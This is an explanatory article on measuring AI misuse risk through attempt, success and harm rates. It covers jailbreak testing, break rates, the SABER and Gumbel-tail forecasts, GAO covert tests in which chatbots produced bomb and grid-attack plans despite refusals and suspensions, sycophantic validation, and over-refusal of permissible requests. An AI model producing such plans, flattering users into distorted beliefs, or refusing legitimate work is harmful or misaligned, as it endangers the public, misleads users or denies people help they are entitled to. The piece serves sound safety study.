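# Attempt rate, success rate and harm rate: three frequencies of AI model failure

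## What attempt rate, success rate and harm rate measure

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are AI programs that write text or computer code on request. Their developers want them to help with nearly everything, but not with building a weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Safeguards are the measures developers take against such misuse. The first is usually refusal training, which teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The company may also watch accounts for suspicious patterns and ban some users. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that does all of this and also checks its customers' identities, pays bounties for reports of new vulnerabilities, and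 updates its models against them every 24 hours. Real systems are similar. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers, and the later detection and disruption of abusers.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new one each time. Developers try to find jailbreaks before their users do by using red teams, which are people or programs that search for inputs that make a model fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse.

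When a red team finds an attack that works, the developer learns that the model can fail and roughly how easily a skilled person can make it fail. The developer still doesn't know how many users will try the same attack, or whether those who get an answer can use it to do damage they could not have done anyway. The attempt rate is how often people try, the success rate is how often the model then fails, and the harm rate is how often the failure helps someone do harm. For a single attack, these frequencies can differ by many orders of magnitude.

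### The three frequencies

The attempt rate is how often people try a given attack, per unit of time or usage, such as a million tries a month or three tries per 100,000 conversations. A red team cannot measure it, because the team makes the attempts itself. The company that runs the service can count tries in its logs, though only those it recognises. It also has to decide what counts as one attempt. In most jailbreak tests, an attempt is a single prompt or conversation. Clymer and colleagues use the word to mean a person with little relevant experience spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which could easily involve hundreds of prompts.

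The success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what its safeguards should prevent. When the figure comes from a test, researchers call it the attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as a survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. Which probability it estimates depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, what the attackers could do, what the judge (the person or program that grades the responses) counted as a success, and how the testers combined the results of repeated tries.

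That last choice can change the figure greatly. Some testers report a break rate, the share of test scenarios in which at least one of many tries succeeded. In one of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a success rate of 2% per try would then have a break rate of about 87% over 100 tries. Real tries are not independent, since an attacker may learn from each refusal or may keep failing for the same reason, so the true break rate could be higher or lower.

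The word "success" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. In red teaming, it means only that the model misbehaved. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses "probability of success" for the chance that a criminal completes every step of a cyberattack against the victim, which can fail even if the criminal has jailbroken a model.

The harm rate is the share of successful attempts that give the user usable help towards real harm, beyond what they could have got without the model. Forbidden text can be unusable because it is wrong, vague or too difficult for the reader to act on. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes an increase in knowledge from "real uplift", which occurs only when a beginner becomes able to carry out a complex technical task competently. The pilot study was too small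 to give statistically significant results, so it does not provide a harm rate.

The other half of the definition, "beyond what they could have got without the model", refers to uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. Researchers sometimes use the word more broadly. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), studies of human performance apply it to any measurable gain from AI, regardless of risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people perform a task with the model and H is how well they perform it with ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing.

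An invented example shows how uplift affects the harm rate. Suppose that 100 novices all jailbreak a model and ask for help with the same harmful task. With the model's answers, 15 of them can complete it, but 10 of those 15 could have done so with a search engine and a library. U is 15/10, or 1.5, and the harm rate is 5%, because only five people needed the model's help to be able to complete the task. U and the harm rate need not rise together. If nobody could complete the task alone and one person in the hundred can with the model, U is infinite but the harm rate is only 1%. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has created a new capability.

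The harm rate is probably the least measured of the three frequencies. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do without the model. The exercises therefore produce a success rate but no harm rate.

### The chain from attempts to harm

The three frequencies fit together in one formula:

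expected harm = attempts × P(success | attempt) × P(usable harm | success) × damage

The vertical bar means "given". P(success | attempt) is the success rate, the probability that the model fails given that somebody has tried the attack. P(usable harm | success) is the harm rate, the probability that the user gets usable extra help given that the model has failed. Damage is the average loss from one harmful outcome, measured in money, lives or another unit the analyst chooses. Risk analysts multiplied terms like these long before language models existed.

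The success rate applies only to people who attempt an attack, and the harm rate only to those who succeed. If different people start attempting attacks, the success rate can change even though the model has not. The harm rate can also change if different people succeed.

The average success rate also depends on which attacks people choose. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the attacks in conversations from a red-teaming challenge into seven families. The most popular family appeared in 696 conversations, 51% of the total, but a different family had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. An average over the whole challenge would mostly describe the popular family and would poorly predict what happens when someone picks the most effective one. Some participants got what they wanted just by asking, without using any attack technique.

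*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds the same point into a model of cyberattacks, where "success" means the intrusion rather than the jailbreak. The model assumes that AI leads less skilled people to attempt the most demanding kinds of intrusion and that most of them fail. These extra attempts therefore have a lower success rate than those of existing experts, even though AI raises the success rate for easier kinds of attack. The assumption seems reasonable, though it isn't based on measurement, and an analyst who multiplied the newcomers' attempts by the experts' success rate would overestimate the harm.

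### The unit problem

A rate of AI misuse may be per query, conversation, user, campaign (a sustained effort by one person or group) or year. Multiplying rates with different units gives a meaningless number, and the mistake is easy to make because a percentage does not show its unit.

The success rate per query does not determine the success rate per campaign, which could be far higher or far lower. Suppose a test shows that an attack works on 2% of queries, and an analyst expects ten criminal campaigns a year. Multiplying ten by 2% gives 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years, but this treats each campaign as a single query. If each campaign involves 100 queries, the ten campaigns send 1,000 queries and get about 20 forbidden answers. That does not amount to 20 successful campaigns, because a campaign usually needs more than one answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defends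 the company's safeguards partly on the grounds that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that a safeguard can stop the attacker at any of them.

Figures from ordinary use show the gap between units without any guesswork about criminals. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages did. Someone who quoted only the figure for messages would make the problem look seven times rarer. Both can be right, because most messages from a person in crisis are about something else. It is possible to convert one into the other, but only with further information. In August 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent more than 3 billion messages a day, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit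 700 million weekly users* (2025). At that scale 0.07% of users is 490,000 people a week and 0.01% of messages is about 2.1 million messages a week, or some four messages for each person. (The calculation is rough, since OpenAI published the shares two months after the totals and rounded both.)

Risk modellers choose the unit before they estimate anything. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the number of actors, the number of attacks each launches per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack. Multiplying these gives economic damage per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same steps more generally and compares the result with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI.

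### Two attacks compared

Two imaginary attacks on the same chatbot show how much the choice of measure matters. Attack X is a trick that has spread on social media. A great many people try it, mostly out of curiosity, but it seldom works. Attack Y is elaborate and little known, but it usually works, and the people who use it tend to have a purpose beyond curiosity. All figures are per month, each attempt is one conversation, and each harm does the same damage whichever attack led to it.

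| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Success rate | 2% | 80% |
| Failures of the model | 20,000 | 40 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected harms | 0.2 | 0.8 |

X has 500 times as many failures as Y, but Y is expected to cause four times as many harms. Y's expected harms average 0.8 a month, or nearly ten a year, compared with two or three a year from X.

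A safety team with time to fix only one of these would choose X if it tracked the number of failures and Y if it tracked expected harm. Blocking X completely would reduce the monthly count of failures by 99.8% and expected harm by 20%, while blocking Y would barely change the count but reduce expected harm by 80%.

The ranking is fragile, though. X would match Y if its harm rate were 1 in 25,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and it is hard to imagine a study that could tell those two rates apart. X would also overtake Y if a typical X case did more than four times as much damage as a typical Y case. The example shows that ranking attacks by failures can give the opposite order from ranking them by harm, but not that rare, reliable attacks are always worse.

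X and Y also show the error that can result from multiplying figures from different groups of people. Together the attacks account for 1,000,050 attempts, 20,040 failures and one expected harm. An analyst who had only the total number of attempts, the overall harm rate of 1 in 20,040 and a red team's success rate of 80% for Y might multiply the three and predict about 40 harms a month. That prediction would be 40 times too high, even though each figure is correct for the group it describes.

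### The inflated error and the complacent error

People who know only some of these rates tend to overstate or understate the problem. They overstate it when they treat a success rate from a hard test as if it described ordinary use. For example, a newspaper that learned of Y's 80% success rate might report that the chatbot's safeguards fail four times out of five, when they fail that often only for the 50 people a month who try Y.

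Testing on difficult prompts can greatly inflate a failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.822 for harassment on a set of difficult prompts, which means that about 18% of its responses broke the company's rules. OpenAI also took real conversations, had the model write a new final reply to each, and estimated that harassment violations would occur in 0.056% of conversation turns in ordinary traffic. The first rate is about 300 times the second, mainly because OpenAI built the difficult set around cases in which its earlier models had done badly. OpenAI warned in the card that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average traffic, and it gave the same warning for Astra.

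The lower figure is a prevalence, the share of real conversations or users (here, of conversation turns) in which an event occurs. It therefore combines how often people raise the subject with how often the model then fails. OpenAI called the estimate experimental, and it excluded safeguards that operate outside the model. OpenAI then changed its method, and three months after the first estimate it forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of that change, the drop from the earlier 56 per 100,000 is not a sixfold improvement. OpenAI's like-for-like comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content, on average, from both models.

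The opposite, complacent error is to conclude that failures do not matter because they are rare among all conversations. In the example, Y causes 40 failures a month but accounts for four-fifths of the expected harm. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on remarks by OpenAI's Adam Fry. On a service of that size, 40 failures come to one for every 30 million weekly users. A reviewer who read a million random conversations would very probably see none of them, and they would not show up on a dashboard of average behaviour.

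The inflated error leaves out how many people try the attack, and the complacent error leaves out what happens after it works. The same person can make both errors, by panicking over a test score for rude language and then dismissing a rare route to serious harm because the logs show no sign of it.

### Failures without an attacker

Some of the failures that worry developers most involve no attacker. For example, a person in distress writes to a chatbot and gets a bad answer. The three rates still apply if "attempt" is read as "exposure". The attempt rate is then how often people in a vulnerable state bring their problem to the model. The success rate is the share of those exposures in which the model responds badly, and the harm rate is the share of bad responses that leave the person worse off than they would have been without the model.

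Even rare exposure can involve many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026 would be 1.8 million people. OpenAI acknowledged that these cases are difficult to count and compared the task to screening for rare diseases. Suppose that one message in 10,000 shows a certain sign, and that a detector is right 99% of the time. Out of 10,000 messages, it will flag the one real case and about 100 false ones.

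Like a jailbreak score, a test score for the next factor can make failures seem more common than they are. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a new test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.273, and the October version scored 0.926. This test also used deliberately hard cases, so the August score does not show that 73% of all replies to people in that condition were bad. The failure rate on the test fell by about 90% between the two versions. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% for challenging conversations of this kind, which is still a large improvement. It did not give the starting rate, so the number of bad replies and the number of people they hurt remain unknown.

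It is not always clear whether a user is an attacker or a bystander. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which an AI assistant risked distorting a user's view of reality. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the assistant emphatically agreed with what the user already believed. Most commonly, users sought out this agreement and built on it. These users make the failure more likely without trying to defeat a safeguard. In most of the groups of conversations that the study identified, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Counting failures by message could miss this, because each reply may look harmless even when the whole conversation does not.

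### Which number should decide

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about which number should guide safety decisions. Some would use the success rate, because developers can measure it before release and because people who mean harm may soon have an attack that works in a test. Others would count failures in real use, because a bad output matters little if it almost never occurs in practice. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz prefers this approach for most kinds of disallowed content. Others would count only added harm, since a failure that gives people nothing they could not already get does not make the world more dangerous. And some hold that a developer has to estimate all three frequencies and multiply them, however uncertain the estimates, because ranking risks by any one of them alone can give the wrong order.

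## The case for acting on the success rate

The main argument for acting on the success rate is that attackers choose their attacks. A fault in an ordinary product affects users more or less at random, so the number of past failures is a fair guide to how many will follow. Someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot looks for weak points. They can repeat a failed attack or try another, and they can share one that works. People who take this security view think a working attack is reason enough to strengthen the safeguards, even when the logs contain hardly any uses of it, because the count could rise as soon as others learn about it.

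Red-teaming competitions give this argument some support. NIST, the US standards agency, describes one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. They found at least one working attack against every model. Some types of attack often worked across different models and scenarios, so someone could reuse one without the skill or patience needed to find it. But finding a working attack in a competition with over 250,000 attempts doesn't show that a lone attacker would have found it.

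### How retries add up

By the retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a success rate of 2% per try becomes about 87% over 100 independent tries. At 2% per try, an attacker needs 35 tries for an even chance of success and 149 for a 95% chance. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.2%, the attacker needs about 1,500 tries for the same 95% chance. That would deter most people typing by hand, but a program could send that many requests quickly unless the company noticed and closed the account. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that tests with one try per request understate the risk because attackers can automate thousands of tries in parallel.

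The formula can be badly wrong if some requests get past the safeguards much more easily than others. For example, two models could each have an average success rate of 2% on 100 harmful requests. The first might comply with each request 2% of the time, while the second always complies with two of the requests and never with the other 98. After 100 tries at each request, an attacker would have answers to about 87 requests from the first model but only two from the second.

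### Attack success rate and break rate

Because the average hides this difference, some testers report the break rate alongside the ASR. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both for Beam, a model that anyone can download and run. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, attacked Beam with an automated red team called Shade. The scenarios, each a concrete harmful task, included 50 in biology, 50 in chemistry and 100 in cybersecurity, along with others on propaganda, crime and the hijacking of agents. Shade could make up to 200 attempts at each. In the tests of harmful requests, an attempt was a single message, so 200 attempts could fit into far fewer than 200 conversations. In biology and chemistry, an answer counted as a success only if it earned roughly 70% of the points on a detailed marking scheme.

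The ASR was low in every field. Shade broke a scenario if at least one attempt succeeded, and it broke fewer than half of the scenarios in biology and chemistry but most of them in the other fields. Even a low ASR can produce a high break rate over many attempts. If each attempt at a scenario had an independent 0.35% chance of success, Shade would have an even chance of breaking it within 200 attempts.

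Reflection AI points out that Shade deliberately explores many unproductive paths, which lowers the ASR. A more efficient search could raise the ASR without any change in the model. The break rate is closer to what a determined attacker cares about, but it also depends on how many attempts the testers make, so a break rate after 200 attempts is not directly comparable to one after ten.

An attack can still succeed after a test records no successes. In a separate test, Reflection AI hid hostile instructions in material that Beam read while working as an agent. With an extra defensive policy, Beam followed none of them in 560 episodes of one version of the test. The company warns that such a result does not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks, and it doesn't prove a zero rate against the same attack either. If the true rate were 0.5%, testers would still see no successes in 560 independent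 tries about 6% of the time, and an attacker with 200 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

### Forecasting failures that a test does not see

A safety test may contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular service handles billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use a small test to forecast failures across a much larger number of queries, including failures that never occur in the test.

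A model can respond to the same prompt in different ways, so a prompt that usually draws a refusal may occasionally draw a forbidden answer. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester who runs each prompt once sees only a pass or a failure. Estimating the elicitation probability also shows how likely a prompt that passed is to fail on another run.

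Suppose that users send n queries, with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The researchers define three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. It describes the most effective prompt that anyone happened to send.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It counts only prompts that produce the behaviour routinely.
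- Aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of at least one failure when the model responds to each query once.

Aggregate risk follows the retry formula, except that each try can have a different probability. It can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, yet at least one failure is almost certain.

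Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts that the test does contain. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, shows that the top end of many distributions follows one of three patterns. The researchers assume the one known as the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the share S of prompts that score above ψ follows an approximately straight line on a logarithmic scale:

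log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

The danger can grow quickly. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and that one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved. If the line stays straight, the exponent will halve again with every further factor of ten, so one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 1 in 100, and one in 100,000 will exceed 1 in 10. A tester who ran 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no failure.

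To check the Gumbel-tail method, the researchers used an AI model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For most of this work they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than collecting and grading thousands of full answers. They compared the method with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

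When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure developers. The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the Gumbel-tail forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about six and the baseline forecasts by a factor of thousands.

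The researchers also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to a real jailbreak test, in which they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its tries 75% of the time. Another experiment had no attacker. The model received 100,000 different sets of instructions for ordinary jobs and answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

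If a forecast of 1% is accurate to within an order of magnitude, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Even so, a rough forecast is more informative than a zero for a developer whose test found nothing. A more serious limitation is that the method assumes later queries resemble those in the test and attackers do not adapt to the model's responses. It is hard to know whether this is true of real users. The longest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions that a large service handles.

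The forecast also needs a value for n, the number of queries, so people who favour the success rate still have to make an assumption about attempts. Instead of the number of tries people make today, they use the number an attacker has the resources to make, which is often a more cautious assumption.

### From a hundred tries to a thousand

Feng and colleagues later studied a fixed list of harmful requests and asked what share an attacker would break within N tries at each. They call this share ASR@N, though it is a break rate in the sense used for Beam. A simple way to predict it is to try each request 100 times, put its observed success rate into the retry formula and average the results, but this underestimates the risk from requests that never succeed in the test. The formula treats their success rate as zero and predicts that they will never break. A request with a true success rate of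 0.5% has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 tries, but less than a 1% chance of never succeeding in 1,000.

Their method, called SABER, estimates how the success rates vary across all the requests together. It assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Under that assumption, the share of requests that remain unbroken falls in proportion to N^(−α) once N is large. A tester who has measured the share broken after n tries can then predict the share broken after N:

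ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose an attacker has broken 60% of requests after 100 tries each, and α is 0.4. Going from 100 tries to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken 40% by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.4. That leaves 16% unbroken, so the predicted break rate is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the break rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the obvious method. In one case the true break rate was 92.6%, and SABER predicted 89.4% while the obvious method predicted 77.2%.

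The ranking of attacks could also change with the number of tries. One attack did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who defended only against the attack with the higher one-try success rate might therefore leave the model open to the more dangerous one.

SABER adds to the earlier work by estimating how many tries per request an attacker would need to break a given share of requests. In three cases, it estimated that breaking 95% of requests would take 197, 382 and 466 tries, and the actual numbers were 223, 320 and 484. SABER also needs only pass-or-fail results, which outside testers can collect, whereas most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues used probabilities read directly from the model.

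The two models were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The values of α and β are also specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and may not hold for another. Finally, the mathematics treats the tries as independent, although real ones are not. For example, an attacker whose account the company closed after 20 tries would never reach 1,000.

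### How long an expert needs

Time is another way to measure how hard a safeguard is to break. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described his team's search for universal jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team needed about ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. It had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

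One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Across the latest models from different companies, the times ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours. Davies attributed the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers, and said that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The same model can seem secure in a company's report and easy to fool on social media, perhaps because the company has put most of its effort into a narrow set of dangerous topics.

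Davies called time a rough metric. The hours are those of specialists with long practice, so an ordinary user might need much longer or never succeed. The forty-fold difference between the first two models may also overstate the progress, because the team broke the earlier one with a public attack it already knew and didn't have to find a new one. For people who favour the success rate, the ease of reusing a known attack is an argument for acting early. If somebody published the attack that took seven hours to find, the next person might need only minutes to use it until the developer fixed the flaw. Davies also expected determined attackers to develop more sophisticated methods as defences improved, as his own team had done.

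### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, tested whether people without specialist AI skills could do something similar. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms at the time. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and did not publish which platform produced which result.

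*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prepared prompts from published sources and improvised after all of these prompts failed. They planned to stop if a platform had produced nothing feasible after 24 working hours, but every platform produced an attack plan in less than 12. Each platform's safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them all with common techniques. GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

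GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, but did not build a device. It considered a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided, which does not show that the attack would succeed. The site visits also showed that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see, as Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

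These checks make the tests stronger evidence than a jailbreak score from an automated judge, but ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform. If each run had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in 16. The results show that a persistent person could get a plan from each of these platforms in spring 2026, but they do not give a precise success rate. The companies say they have since strengthened their safeguards.

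OpenAI's response illustrates the gap between the rate per answer and the break rate. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. GAO still obtained a plan it considered viable.

GAO did not measure how often real users attempt such attacks or how much the platforms add to other sources. ABC News cites authorities who say that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, but isolated cases are not enough to estimate an attempt rate. GAO said that the information was not new and that the platforms had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved could matter a great deal, but the amount is unknown because nobody in the tests tried to make the same plans without AI.

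Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, went further, saying it was "a question of when — not if" somebody would use AI to carry out a major attack unless Congress acted. She also announced hearings on AI risks. In line with the security view, she treated a demonstration that the attack was possible as enough reason to act, without waiting for a count of the people attempting it.

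### When one success is enough

The obvious objection is that a failure can be possible but rare. A red team might find an attack that no criminal would ever discover, and the developer might spend months working on it while a more ordinary failure harmed thousands of users. Jones and colleagues similarly warn that a search for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in practice.

The usual reply is that for the gravest harms, one success may be enough. Suppose five people a year use an attack that always works, and one success in 10,000 leads to a disaster that kills ten million people. The disaster would occur on average once every 2,000 years, but the expected loss would be 5,000 lives a year. At the same frequencies, a fraud that cost its victim $5,000 would cause an expected loss of $2.50 a year, so a low attempt rate is a good reason to ignore the fraud but not the disaster.

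The reply holds only if one completed attack would do enormous, irreversible damage and the model's answer would bring somebody meaningfully closer to carrying it out. A biological weapon that could start an epidemic is the clearest case, because the damage can spread far beyond where the attack began. Some cyberattacks on essential services might also qualify, but most intrusions would not. For harassment, ordinary scams and offensive text, each success does limited harm, so the total depends heavily on how many there are. The total harm from bad advice to people in distress also depends heavily on how often it happens. A single death is a terrible loss, but a developer trying to prevent as many deaths as possible still needs to know which failures are common.

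The bomb and grid attacks in GAO's tests fall in between. One such attack could kill many people, and most governments would work hard to prevent it, but it would not keep spreading as an epidemic can. If the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, blocking the chatbot might only delay the attack.

The reply can seem stronger than it is to people who forget that a red team's success is a forbidden answer, not a completed attack. A person who has the answer may still lack materials or skill, or may be caught. For the most severe harms, even a small chance that someone overcomes all these obstacles can justify action, but that chance has to be estimated from evidence about the obstacles, not from the jailbreak alone.

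Treating any working attack as sufficient reason to act also poses a practical problem. The UK institute's team and the participants in NIST's competition broke every model they tried, so testing only whether a model can fail doesn't distinguish one model from another. The number of tries or hours an attacker needs is more useful, because it can show whether a safeguard has improved and which topics remain easy to exploit.

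Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate questions. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam responded with an answer or a clarifying question to only 70.8% of permissible requests on sensitive subjects. A developer that tightened its safeguards on every topic where Shade got past them would probably cause more refusals of legitimate requests. These refusals are easier to justify for a narrow set of biological requests than for every subject on which somebody might misuse an answer.

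## The case for counting failures in real use

A company whose chatbot serves hundreds of millions of people has to decide which failures to fix first, and a red team cannot tell it which failures those people encounter. People who favour counting failures in real use think the company should estimate the prevalence of each kind of failure by counting the bad replies in a random sample of conversations, then start with the most common kinds. They give little weight to an attack that works in a test until something like it appears in the sample.

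### What content platforms count

Social media companies adopted measures of this kind years before chatbots became popular. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines prevalence as views of content that breaks the site's rules, as a share of all content views. The company estimates it by labelling a sample of content to find how much breaks the rules. Prevalence depends on how often people see a post, regardless of how long it stays up. In Facebook's example, a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in half an hour. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to air-quality monitoring, in which regulators check what percentage of the air is nitrogen dioxide.

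When Facebook began reporting on hate speech, its software had found only 23.6% of the posts the company removed, and people had found the rest. By 2021 the software's share was over 97%. Facebook (2021) still called prevalence its most important metric, because the software's share of removals does not show how much hate speech the company failed to remove. Prevalence is estimated from a random sample, which can reveal posts that both the software and users missed, if reviewers recognise them. A sample of ordinary chatbot conversations can likewise show what a company's safeguards missed, which a tally of blocked requests and banned accounts does not.

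YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated proportion of video views in a quarter that violate YouTube's guidelines, excluding spam. YouTube takes a sample of views, rather than of videos, and sends the videos that were viewed to reviewers. The rate was about 0.16% when the company first disclosed it in 2021, according to BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*. It had fallen by more than 70% since late 2017.

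These metrics have weaknesses that would also affect a chatbot company that used them. Google warns that YouTube's rate of violating views will rise if its guidelines expand to cover a new type of video, even if people watch the same videos as before. The rate also counts every violating view equally, whether the video contains a crude insult or recruits for a terrorist group. Facebook considered more than views when it decided what to remove first, and compared its queue to triage in an emergency room, where the most critical cases go first.

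### How often people try

Few studies measure how often ordinary users try to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed users about this in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. The main survey covered 906 of these regular users.

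People can jailbreak a chatbot without thinking of it as jailbreaking, so the researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task and, if so, whether they had tried to make it produce what it had refused. Of the 351 people who remembered a refusal, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times. Together, they make up about two-thirds of those who remembered a refusal and about a quarter of the whole sample.

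Their motives were mostly mild. They included exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120), and some people gave more than one reason. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure that the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking".

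The survey does not strictly give an attempt rate, because it shows how many people had ever tried to get around a refusal, not how often. It also combines every method and every kind of request, so someone who reworded a harmless question counts the same as someone who wanted help with a crime. Participants may have forgotten or concealed some attempts. Still, if a quarter of regular users have tried, the number who try must be a very poor guide to the number who are dangerous.

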